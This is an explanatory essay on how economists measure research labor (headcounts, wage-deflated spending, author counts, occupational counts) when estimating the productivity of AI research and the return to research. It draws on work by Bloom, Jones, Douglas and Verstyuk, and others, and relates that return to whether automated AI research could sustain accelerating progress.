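# Measuring the research labor behind frontier AI: headcounts, payrolls and talent

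## Why the count of researchers decides the productivity estimate

Research productivity is the rate at which a technology improves divided by the amount of research that goes into improving it. Economists have estimated it for computer chips, crops and medicines, mostly to learn whether new ideas are becoming harder to find. More recently they have estimated it for artificial intelligence, particularly at frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. They want to know what happens once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Progress could speed up without more people or chips if each improvement makes the next round of research productive enough, but it would slow down if ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

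Estimates of research productivity divide the pace of AI progress by the amount of research. Much of the debate is about the pace of progress, but the amount of research affects the estimate just as much, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

### Progress divided by research

The accounting fits on one line, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the basis of their study:

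rate of progress = research productivity × research input

Nobody observes research productivity directly. It is whatever remains after one divides the rate of progress by the input. In terms of growth rates the product turns into a sum, so

growth of research productivity = growth of the rate of progress − growth of research input

An error in the measured growth of research input produces an equal and opposite error in estimated productivity growth. Suppose a technology improves at a steady pace while the true research input grows by 10 percent a year. Research productivity is then falling by about 10 percent a year. An analyst whose count of researchers grows by 15 percent a year will report a fall of about 15 percent a year, and one whose count stays flat will report no fall.

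A constant undercount does much less harm than one that changes over time. If a count misses half the researchers every year, productivity looks twice as high as it is, but its trend is unaffected. Bloom and colleagues raise the concern that coverage may have changed in their own data. If the records miss more of the spending in early years than in later ones, research seems to grow faster than it did, and its productivity seems to fall faster.

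Their work on cancer shows how much the choice of count can matter. They measured output in years of life saved, and they measured research input first by all scientific publications on the disease and then by publications on clinical trials only. Between 1975 and 2006 the first count grew 3.5-fold and the second 14.1-fold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 on the first count and 4.8 on the second. Both calculations use the same years of life saved, so the fourfold difference in the results comes entirely from how research input was counted.

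### The Jones law of motion

The identity gives no reason for productivity to rise or fall. For that one needs a model, and the usual one goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Growth theory at the time implied that a country with more researchers would grow permanently faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialized economies did not bear this out. His amended model makes new ideas depend both on the research input and on the stock of ideas already found. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion. With R for the research input, it reads

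g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, g_A is its growth rate, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The meaning of A depends on the field. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. By one simple yardstick in the paper, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700.

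The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress rises when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the research input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because teams duplicate each other's work or race for the same result, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.75, doubling the input raises the rate by about 68 percent.

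The exponent β (beta) describes how the ideas already found affect the search for new ones. In the later survey *Growth and Ideas*, Jones separates two forces. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective (the "standing on shoulders" effect), but they can also make new ideas harder to find, because the obvious ones are found first. β captures the net effect. If it is zero, a team of constant size can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, whereas if it is positive, the growth rate the same team achieves falls each year.

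Earlier ideas can still help researchers when β is positive. At β = 0.5, for example, a researcher who starts from a better technology adds more to it, in absolute terms, than a predecessor did. But the addition grows more slowly than the technology itself, so the percentage improvement per researcher falls.

The amount of apparent duplication that λ must account for depends on how research labor is counted. When a lab doubles its staff by hiring weaker people, its headcount doubles but its research output does not, and the shortfall looks like duplicated effort. A measure based on pay would rise by less, assuming the weaker people earn less, and would leave a smaller gap to explain. This is one reason Bloom and colleagues give for setting λ to one in their main results. Exponents from two studies that count labor differently are therefore not really comparable.

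### The return to research

Estimating λ and β separately takes a lot of data. Erdil and colleagues calculate that it requires knowing the level of the technology on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. Most researchers use a shortcut instead.

Suppose progress is steady, so that g_A is constant. The right-hand side of the law of motion must then be constant as well, which means that R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Writing g_R for the growth rate of the research input, λ · g_R = β · g_A, and so

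return to research = λ / β = g_A / g_R

Both exponents drop out of the calculation, so it requires only the growth rates of the technology and of research input. The return is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. If efficiency quadruples while research input doubles, the return is two.

Growth in research input is the whole denominator of the estimated return, so a count that grows twice as fast as the true input halves the estimate. For AI, an error of this kind can move the estimate across the important threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures input by the staff numbers of AI labs and estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency. The paper's range for input growth is roughly 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year. With progress held at the paper's central figure, the return falls from about 1.4 at the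 low end of that range to 0.8 at the high end.

In his calculation, learning the pace of efficiency gains would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, and learning the true growth of research input would remove 11 percent. Both sources he cites for his central figure are counts of staff, so the 11 percent reflects doubt about how fast headcount grew, and probably little of the doubt about whether headcount is the right thing to count.

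The shortcut also depends on steady progress. If progress is accelerating, the law of motion implies that λ · g_R exceeds β · g_A, so the ratio of growth rates is below the true return. This could easily happen after a burst of hiring that has not yet produced results. Erdil and colleagues recommend the ratio only for rough estimates and warn that it can mislead when λ is small. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a reasonable benchmark for the past because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but do not expect it to hold if AI systems start to speed up research substantially.

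### Falling productivity is not a low return

Research productivity can fall even when the return to research is above one, as it did for computer chips. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. If λ is one, β is 7/35, or 0.2, and the return is five. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell more slowly, at about 5 percent a year. But technology in general improved by only about 1.5 percent a year, so β is above three and the return is about 0.3.

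So the industry with the steeper fall in productivity had by far the higher return. The identity implies that when progress is steady, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research input grows, whatever the return. Chip makers expanded their research very quickly, plausibly because demand for better chips made the extra effort worth paying for.

A return of one is an important threshold only when the technology supplies its own researchers. As long as people do all the research, a staff of fixed size makes slower and slower percentage progress whenever β is positive, even if the return is five. Once AI systems do the research, making them twice as efficient to run gives a lab twice as much research labor on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the three possible cases. If the return is below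 one, progress fades over time. If it is exactly one, progress continues at the same rate. If it is above one, each doubling of research produces more than enough progress for the next doubling, so progress accelerates for as long as the return stays above one and nothing else limits it.

A lab could therefore find that each of its researchers achieves less every year and still have a return well above one.

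### More than one input

Besides researchers, AI labs use experimental compute, the computing power for trial runs and tests, and they increasingly pay for the computing power that runs AI systems as research assistants. R then has to stand for research effort, meaning all of these inputs combined. If compute has grown faster than staff, counting only staff understates the growth of research effort and overstates the return.

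Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each one by its cost share, the fraction of research spending that goes to it:

g_R = (share of input 1 × growth of input 1) + (share of input 2 × growth of input 2) + …

An input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes to research if labs minimize costs. A lab that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between staff and compute until the last dollar on each buys the same amount of additional research. The price of each input is then proportional to what one more unit of it adds. Multiplying that price by the quantity used and dividing by total spending gives the input's cost share, which equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. The derivation also assumes that doubling every input doubles research effort. This assumption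 loses no generality, because research effort has no natural unit and λ accounts for any diminishing returns to scale.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the correction. Suppose a lab spends 30 percent of its research budget on staff and 70 percent on compute, with staff doubling and compute tripling each year. The formula uses the logarithms of these growth factors, about 0.69 for a doubling and 1.10 for a tripling. Weighted by budget share, they sum to 0.98, which means research effort grows about 2.7-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the return to research is 1.10 divided by 0.98, or 1.12. Counting staff alone would give 1.58.

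Real labs don't optimize perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues answer that the shares still reflect what a lab believes each input is worth. That seems fair, but it doesn't cover a lab that can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price. Such a lab would spend more on compute if it could, so the share of its spending that goes to compute understates what compute contributes.

One can also start from the growth of total research spending and subtract the growth of input prices, which in principle gives the same answer. But no ready-made price index fits the mix of compute, which gets cheaper quickly, and labor, which does not.

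Both routes need figures that labs mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems for research. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers.

### What a labor measure can count

Even with perfect cost shares, estimating productivity requires a growth rate for research labor, which, unlike compute, has no obvious physical units.

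Ideally, one would try several measures of research input and keep whichever best explains the record of progress. Erdil and colleagues found that this often fails, because no available measure fits the data significantly better than the assumption that research input has no effect. The choice between measuring people, publications, money or ability therefore has to rest mostly on argument.

A count of people gives everyone the same weight, and the main difficulty is deciding whom to include. Erdil and colleagues note that, for progress in computer chess, one could defend counting only the developers of the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group starts from a small base and can grow far faster than the broad one, so using the narrow count gives a lower estimate of the return to research effort. Company headcounts also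 rise when a lab hires salespeople, even if it does no more research.

Publications are easier to collect for a whole field and over several decades. But in the cancer figures, two reasonable rules about which papers to include gave very different growth rates. Publishing habits can also change while the amount of research stays the same.

Research labor can be measured by dividing spending by a wage or some other price, which gives a highly paid researcher more weight than a poorly paid one. This makes sense if pay tracks contribution. It works less well when employers are large enough to affect pay, because part of any increase in spending then goes to higher pay for the same work.

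The remaining option is to weight each person by an estimate of ability. Jones does a version of this in the fuller model of *Growth and Ideas*, which adjusts research labor for human capital, roughly the skill that people acquire through education. Tadepalli objects to adding all researchers into a single total, as the standard model does, whatever the weights. It implies that some sufficiently large number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and he finds that implausible. Better estimates of ability would change how many students it takes, but some number would always be enough as long as the law of motion uses a single total for research input.

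## Research spending divided by a wage: the measure of Bloom and colleagues

Bloom and colleagues measure research labor by dividing what an industry or a country spends on research each year by what a highly educated worker earned that year. They call the result the effective number of researchers, which is the number of people the research budget could have hired if all of it had gone to salaries. An industry that spends $10 billion when such a worker earns $100,000 has 100,000 effective researchers, even if its labs employ only 40,000 people and the rest of the money pays for equipment and materials.

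Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which they take from a government household survey. This average includes graduates in any job, not just researchers, which affects how the measure treats ability.

### Why a wage and not a price index

The usual way to compare spending across decades is to remove inflation with a price index. Bloom and colleagues use a wage because of the hypothesis they want to test, which is that a constant number of people can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. They work with what growth theorists call a lab-equipment model, in which research uses up goods as well as people's time. Each unit of real research spending E adds the same amount to the technology A:

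increase in A per year = α · E

Dividing both sides by A, and then multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives

g_A = (α · w / A) × (E / w)

The last term is the effective number of researchers, and the term in front of it is research productivity. In this model wages rise in step with technology, so w/A is constant when growth is steady. If the hypothesis is true, measured research productivity should then be constant too.

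Adjusting research spending with a price index instead of a wage would give the wrong answer. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who produce the same percentage progress every year, while their real pay and equipment budgets rise by 2 percent a year along with the rest of the economy. Progress per real dollar falls by 2 percent a year, but dividing spending by the wage gives a constant number of researchers and constant productivity. The intuition, according to the What's New Under the Sun essay *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, is that research equipment gets better or cheaper as an economy grows, so a fixed number of people can do more with it each year.

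Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, compare the measure with the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in the United States and find that the two series are very similar. This gives some support for using the measure as a proxy for headcount across the whole economy. It is weaker evidence for a single industry, where equipment can take a growing share of the budget or researchers' pay can rise faster than that of other graduates.

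### Moore's law

The best-known application is to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also do research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues scaled each conglomerate's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors. They then divided the total by the graduate wage.

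The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth of chip density as constant, so research productivity fell by the same factor. This is the decline of about 7 percent a year given earlier, which halves productivity about every ten years.

The measured rise in research depends on whose spending one includes. It is 8-fold if every firm's research counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under one of the broader definitions, but all the definitions point to steeply falling productivity. Counting Intel alone gives a far larger rise, 347-fold, and a fall in productivity of 13.6 percent a year, because Intel was a young company in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Measuring AI research by the growth of today's leading companies could overstate the rise in the same way.

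Chip research also has aims other than increasing transistor density, such as saving energy. If firms had shifted effort to those aims, measured research productivity would have fallen even if actual productivity had not. But What's New Under the Sun notes that to explain the whole decline, the share of research devoted to density would have to have dropped from 100 percent to about 5 percent, which is hard to believe.

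### Medicine

For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues could again use spending data, this time from an annual survey by the American pharmaceutical industry association. The effective number of researchers rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs that regulators approved each year showed little trend for most of that time. Approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered somewhat, for a 5-fold decline over the whole period. Bloom and colleagues prefer their evidence on particular diseases because a count of approvals gives a breakthrough the same weight as a drug that hardly anyone uses.

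Bloom and colleagues had no usable spending figures for individual diseases, because it is hard to say how much of a research budget goes to each one, so they counted publications instead. In the cancer figures above, the choice between counting all publications and counting only clinical trials made a fourfold difference. The difference is larger for heart disease. Between 1968 and 2011, all publications on it grew 5.1-fold and publications on clinical trials grew 24.2-fold, so research productivity fell 5.3-fold by the first count and 25.3-fold by the second. For breast cancer, from 1975 to 2006, the corresponding falls were 8.2-fold and 22.6-fold.

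Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985 each clinical trial publication corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one.

The publication counts include no wage or price, so they lack the main advantage of the spending measure. A report on a trial with 50 patients counts as much as a report on a trial with 10,000. If trials became larger and more expensive over these decades, research effort grew faster than the number of trials.

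### How pay enters the count

The measure counts researchers in proportion to their pay, so one who earns twice the average graduate wage counts as two effective researchers. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers on $200,000 each and hires another 100 on $100,000 each. Its headcount doubles, but its payroll rises by only half. If the average graduate wage hasn't changed, its effective number of researchers also rises by half, which is correct if the new researchers contribute half as much as the existing ones.

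The measure only works with a wage from outside the lab, which must reflect the price of a fixed amount of ability. If the lab divided its payroll by its own average salary, it would just get its headcount, 100 before the hiring and 200 after, with no adjustment for quality.

Dividing by an outside wage can make a pay rise look like an increase in researchers, though. Suppose the lab doubles everyone's salary to stop a rival from poaching them. The effective number of researchers doubles, the research stays the same, and measured productivity halves. The weights are right only if pay follows contribution, or at least if the gap between them is stable. The trend is unaffected if an employer always pays researchers 70 percent of what their work is worth, but it is distorted if the employer paid 70 percent a few years ago and pays 100 percent now.

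The yardstick itself may also have shrunk. Many more Americans go to college than in the 1970s, and if the average graduate is less able as a result, the graduate wage has risen too slowly to represent a constant amount of ability. The count of researchers then grows too fast and productivity falls too fast. (Falling average ability among researchers themselves is a separate matter, since their lower pay already reduces their weight.)

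Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with a wage that grows 1 percentage point a year faster. For Moore's law, research productivity then declines by 5.8 percent a year instead of 6.8. When they divide by GDP per person, which the theory also permits, the decline is 5.6 percent. Over four decades, the faster-growing wage reduces the 18-fold rise in researchers to about 12-fold. Research productivity still falls in every case, but the adjustment matters more where the decline is slower. For wheat, on the broader definition of research, the faster-growing wage reduces the decline from 3.3 percent to 2.3 percent a year, or by almost a third.

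### The research-capital objection

Dividing the whole budget by a wage converts telescopes, computers and sequencing machines into people. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, argue that this hides what is going on. They treat research capital as an input of its own, a stock of equipment and other assets that labs build up over years of investment and that loses 15 percent of its value annually. With C for this capital and L for the hours that people in research-related occupations work, their equation is

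new ideas = [η · (b_C · C)^ρ + (1 − η) · (b_L · L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here b_C and b_L are the productivities of capital and labor, η sets the weight of capital, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. The important parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which labs raise the ratio of capital to labor when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor. Labs can readily replace people with machines if σ is above one, but if it is below one, the two are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

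Growiec and colleagues estimate σ at 0.7 to 0.8, using American data for 1968 to 2019 and patent applications as the measure of new ideas. They find that the productivity of research labor rose by about 1 percent a year, while that of research capital rose and fell in long swings. The productivity of both inputs together fluctuated around a constant level. They conclude that researchers have lacked the capital they need to find ideas, and that ideas have not become harder to find as such.

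Only one of these two results holds up well. The rise in labor productivity has little to do with capital. Patent applications grew by 3.2 percent a year and research labor by 2.1 percent, so applications per unit of labor rose by about 1.1 percent a year, even without accounting for capital. Bloom and colleagues instead measure research output by its percentage growth. In the same data, the growth rate of patents divided by research labor fell by 1.3 percent a year. When Growiec and colleagues replace patents with the growth rate of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital), the productivity of research labor falls by about 2.5 percent a year.

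What's New Under the Sun gives the example of a cook who invents one new recipe a year. That is 10 percent growth when there are ten recipes and 1 percent when there are a hundred. The cook's productivity is constant if measured in new recipes but falls if measured in percentage growth. Percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether AI progress can sustain itself, because the return to research is a ratio of growth rates. Patent applications are also a weak measure because, as Growiec and colleagues acknowledge, firms may have become more inclined to patent what they invent.

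The estimate of σ is more robust. It stays well below one, at about 0.6 with total factor productivity and between 0.5 and 0.8 for most estimates with highly cited patents. So there is decent evidence that researchers and their equipment are complements in the economy at large. This is a problem for a single count of effective researchers, because it gives a dollar of equipment the same weight as a dollar of salary, whichever the lab is short of.

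### The objection from agriculture

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to how the original paper links research to progress. Both are agricultural economists, and crops were among that paper's main examples. They accept that progress per unit of research effort has fallen, in farming and almost everywhere else, but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive.

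Their reason is that research takes a long time to pay off and its results wear out. A new wheat variety takes years to breed and more years to spread, and then a pest adapts to it or a better variety replaces it. Studies of farm research usually let today's productivity depend on a stock of knowledge K, a weighted sum of research spending over the past 35 or 50 years:

A = c · K^ε

where c is a constant and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock of knowledge grows by 1 percent. If research spending stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, because all the new research goes into replacing knowledge that has become obsolete. Progress then stops as well, even though researchers are as good at their jobs as they ever were.

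Their direct evidence comes from American wheat breeding. Farmers planted about four new varieties a year in the 1920s, 20 to 30 in the 1990s and about 70 by the mid-2010s. Relative to the stock of knowledge from past research, the number of new varieties fell until the early 1990s, was flat until about 2000 and has risen since. This trend is hard to interpret. A variety that replaces one lost to disease is a useful product of research even if yields don't change. But the number of varieties measures activity as well as ideas, and since 1970 patent-like rights have given breeders a reason to release more of them. Wheat yields grew only linearly, so their percentage growth slowed.

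Both sides of the dispute would calculate the same return to research, g_A / g_R, if research grew at a steady rate g_R. The stock of knowledge would then grow at that rate too, so g_A = ε · g_R and the return would be ε. As long as ε is constant, Alston and Pardey would call research productivity constant, while Bloom and colleagues would report a decline, because they divide the same steady progress by a growing number of researchers. They would disagree about what happens if research stops growing, because progress then slows down gradually in the law of motion but eventually ceases in the agricultural model.

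The wheat data allow a more damaging comparison for the wage-based count, one that does not depend on lags. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers working on better wheat seed rose 6.1-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 11.7-fold. Alston and Pardey counted scientists instead and found that the number of full-time-equivalent wheat breeders, public and private, fluctuated around 200 from 1970 onward with little trend. With a flat headcount, the same yields would imply that productivity fell by a factor of about 1.9, which is the slowdown in yield growth alone. The two sources may not cover quite the same research, and the headcount includes only senior scientists. Still, most of the measured decline for wheat depends on whether research is measured by spending or by headcount.

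Alston and Pardey also criticize the wage divisor, calling it perilous to assume that labor is proportional to total spending divided by a wage, especially over long periods. They instead use a price index specific to research. This makes little difference for the economy as a whole. They find that growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, while Bloom and colleagues get about 40-fold with the wage. They wrongly say that the original paper's figure for the whole economy uses a stock of capital where it needs annual spending. The series is gross investment, which is an annual flow.

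### Why the divisor fits AI badly

In the theory behind the measure, equipment gets cheaper relative to labor only as fast as wages rise, perhaps a couple of percent a year. That may be tolerable for plant breeding. It is not for an AI lab, given how fast the price of compute falls. The error is easy to write down. If the growth of research effort is the cost-weighted average from the previous section, then dividing the whole budget by a wage understates it by

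compute's cost share × (growth of wages − growth of compute prices)

When compute prices fall, the bracket is larger than wage growth alone. Suppose a lab's research budget doubles in a year, with half spent on staff and half on compute, while wages rise by 5 percent and the price of compute falls by 30 percent. Dividing the budget by the wage shows research effort growing 1.9-fold. But the lab has 1.9 times as much labor and nearly 2.9 times as much compute, so its research effort is about 2.3 times as large. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year and progress was steady, the wage-based count would put the return to research at 1.7 instead of the correct 1.3.

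The lower count is reasonable for the question Bloom and colleagues asked, whether a fixed number of people can sustain growth, because cheaper compute is a benefit from outside the lab and can be counted as part of research productivity. But someone who wants to know what happens when a lab has much more research labor and the same chips needs to keep cheaper compute separate from research productivity.

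Salaries create an error in the other direction when researchers' pay rises faster than that of other graduates. If the lab in the example had to pay its researchers 40 percent more to keep them, with no change in their ability, while other graduates' pay rose by 5 percent, its doubled staff budget would buy only 1.4 times as much labor. Research effort would then grow about 2.0-fold, and the wage-based figure of 1.9 would be nearly right by accident. A better measure would divide the payroll and the compute bill each by its own price. This requires figures from the labs' accounts and some way to tell a rise in the price of talent from a rise in its quality.

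## Counting the whole field: authors of papers and people in the occupation

AI labs rarely publish accounts detailed enough to separate payroll from compute. Two studies of AI progress instead count people across the whole field. One counts people who publish research papers, and the other counts Americans in computing jobs. These counts don't require budget or wage data, and they go back far enough to show a long-run trend. But that trend is right only if the counts cover a constant share of the people who move the technology forward.

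### Authors as the research input

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's dissertation was the first to test whether ideas are getting harder to find in machine learning. Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, measured research input by counting the unique authors who published papers on each subfield's topics. He used Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings, and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Each author counts once, regardless of how many papers they wrote.

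He measured progress with 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests of, for example, how accurately a program labels a fixed set of images. According to What's New Under the Sun, 56 were for computer vision. The others covered natural language processing and machine learning on graphs, meaning data about networks such as molecules or friendships.

Research effort in computer vision rose about tenfold with no visible acceleration in progress, and the results for the other two subfields were similar. Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4 and 26 percent a year, depending on the subfield and the statistical model. Productivity would halve in about 17 years at the low end of that range and in a little over two at the high end. The 7 percent figure for computer chips falls within the range, so the dissertation doesn't establish whether research productivity has fallen faster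 in machine learning than in chip design.

The fall means that reusing earlier methods, code and datasets ("standing on shoulders") did not make up for the effects of researchers crowding into machine learning ("stepping on toes") or of easy ideas running out.

Benchmarks can give a false impression of falling productivity because most have a ceiling. A program that labels 98 percent of images correctly can gain at most 2 percentage points, however many people work on it. Besiroglu checked for benchmarks near their ceiling and still concluded that productivity had fallen. The choice of scale also matters, since going from 98 to 99 percent raises accuracy by about 1 percent but halves the errors.

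A count of authors also leaves out computing power, which grew much faster in these years, so the estimated decline is probably too small.

### People in an occupation

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a far broader count and include computing power from the start. Their labor input is the number of Americans whom census data classify as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists", from 1970 to 2022. For computing power they take annual American investment in computers, divide it by the price of a unit of processing speed, and add it up over the years after subtracting depreciation. They combine the two as

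Y = P · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is research output, K is computing power, L is labor and P is the productivity of the two inputs together. The exponent α (alpha) is the output elasticity of computing power.

Douglas and Verstyuk take α from payrolls instead of fitting it to the record of AI progress. By the same argument as for cost shares, labor's share of income in a competitive market equals its elasticity. In the 2017 US national accounts, employees' pay was about 80 percent of value added in the scientific research and development services industry. (Value added is an industry's revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services.) That leaves 0.20 for α, compared with 0.45 for the whole economy. With these values, 10 percent more people raise output by about 8 percent, while 10 percent more computing power raises it by 2 percent.

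They compare the equation with six measures of output: the annual numbers of AI papers and AI patents, performance on one language benchmark and one image benchmark, the ratings of chess programs, and their own index, which combines thousands of benchmarks. For each measure, they adjust only its average level. The equation accounts for 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, 73 percent in the index and between 66 and 79 percent in the other three.

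This is less impressive than it sounds, because any two series that grow fairly steadily will fit each other well. Comparing growth rates is more informative. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, and computing power doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that an elasticity of 0.2 accounts for this ratio, since it turns a doubling every two years into one every ten.

But then computing power alone accounts for all the growth in papers and patents, even though the occupation grew too. It grew faster than American employment overall, though much more slowly after 2000. Suppose it grew by 3 percent a year. With computing power doubling every two years, the equation then predicts that papers double about every seven and a half years, and productivity has to fall by 2.4 percent a year to bring the doubling time back to ten years. The study's own comparison shows signs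 of such a fall, with papers and patents mostly above the prediction in the early decades and below it in the last one.

The benchmark index, by contrast, doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the equation implies. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that their series misses a shift of computing power toward AI. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over the same period. With an elasticity of 0.2, that growth alone would double output every two and a half years, close to the index's rate. They acknowledge that using this faster compute growth would also worsen the fit for papers.

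### Who is in the occupation

The same correction should apply to labor, where it would matter more because the elasticity is four times as high. Douglas and Verstyuk accept that the occupation they count is much broader than AI, but argue that this does no harm if AI researchers are a constant proportion of it. A constant proportion is hard to believe for the past fifteen years. If the proportion rose from 2 percent to 10 percent over a decade, AI labor would have grown about 17 percent a year faster than the occupation. At an elasticity of 0.8, that would add about 13 percentage points a year to the growth of research effort, and estimated productivity growth would be too high by the same amount.

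The error is probably made larger because the papers and patents come from worldwide databases, while the labor and computers are American. As research grew faster in other countries, such as China, measured output rose without a matching rise in measured input, which also makes productivity look better than it was.

Counts of a broad occupation also don't show booms and slumps well. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding such as 1974 to 1980, don't stand out in their framework. Their series has only one observation per decade before 2000, so a six-year slump could easily fall between two observations. And a count of all computer scientists would hardly change if a few hundred AI researchers moved to other work.

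The occupation still has some use as a measure. It is a stable official category that does not depend on publishing habits, and it includes people who never write a paper. For the decades before AI research became an industry, when no one can say exactly who belonged to the field, it may be about as good as any other count. It works less well for the recent period, when the AI part of the occupation and the rest of it grew at very different rates.

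### The elasticity of 0.20

The equation's heavy weight on labor depends on the payroll share. Douglas and Verstyuk consider 0.20 an upper bound for computing power, because it also includes the contribution of other inputs, such as energy. For AI companies, though, 0.20 may be too low. When a company rents computing power from a cloud provider, the national accounts treat the cost as a purchase from another firm and exclude it from the company's value added. A lab could therefore spend twice as much on rented compute as on salaries and still have a payroll share of 80 percent.

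If the true elasticity, α, is higher, research effort has grown faster than Douglas and Verstyuk calculate. If computing power doubles every two years and staff grows by 3 percent a year, research effort grows by about 9 percent a year when α is 0.2 and by about 19 percent when it is 0.5. The higher α therefore lowers estimated productivity growth by about 10 percentage points a year.

In support of 0.20, they also cite scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's performance improves with more training compute. The exponents in these laws are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from 0.20. But the similarity is weak evidence, because a scaling law describes larger training runs of the same method, without new ideas, and the 0.20 comes from payrolls in an industry far broader than AI.

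They conclude that the importance of labor is the most underappreciated lesson of their model. It is better to treat this as a consequence of the payroll data than as something the history of AI confirms, because that history would also fit a higher elasticity if productivity or the AI share of computing changed over time in the right way.

### Levels and growth rates

For papers and patents, the equation links researchers' output in a year to that year's inputs. For benchmarks, it links the inputs to the level of performance the field has reached, so if staff and computing power stayed constant, it would predict no further improvement unless productivity rose. Under the law of motion, by contrast, the same staff would keep improving the technology, though at a falling percentage rate if β is positive.

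Douglas and Verstyuk point out that if both inputs shrank in some year, the equation would imply that AI technology got worse, unless one assumed that productivity had risen.

The equation also fixes the return to research in advance. Its two elasticities add up to one, so with constant productivity, doubling both inputs doubles the level of performance. This is a return of exactly one, the threshold at which automated research would just sustain its own pace, so the study can't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

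Comparing the growth of the benchmark index with the growth of research effort would not help either, because the index has no natural unit. It measures progress on accuracy benchmarks by the percentage rise in accuracy, and on error benchmarks by the percentage fall in errors. A rise from 98 to 99 percent accuracy therefore counts as a gain of 1 percent if researchers report accuracy and 50 percent if they report errors. The index also grows when researchers introduce new benchmarks.

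### The constant wage premium

Douglas and Verstyuk use a headcount, so they need some reason to think that the average quality of the people counted did not change. They infer this from average real wages in the occupation, which since 1970 have stayed a roughly constant percentage above average wages in the economy. In a competitive labor market, the gap reflects the extra skill of computer scientists, so a constant gap suggests that it has not changed.

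The reasoning is sensible, but a constant premium shows only that computer scientists kept pace with other workers, who became better educated over those fifty years, not that their quality stayed constant. If schooling made the average worker 0.5 percent more productive each year, computer scientists must have improved at the same rate to keep their premium, or by about 28 percent over the whole period. The headcount leaves out this improvement, so it understates the growth of labor and overstates the growth of productivity.

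The premium might also have stayed flat while average ability fell, because a boom in demand raises pay for a given level of skill and could have offset the lower pay of less experienced newcomers. Average pay cannot show whether this happened, but if it did, the headcount overstates the growth of labor and productivity looks worse than it was.

Even if the premium is a good guide to the occupation, we can learn little from it about AI research. Companies could double the pay of every leading AI researcher, or hire much weaker ones, with almost no effect on the average wage of American computer scientists.

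### A guess in place of a count

Some models need only a starting estimate of how much research takes place. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in AI could automate work and speed up economic growth. It needs the estimate because research on hardware and software makes each dollar of computing power go further in the model. The estimate is a rough guess of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year.

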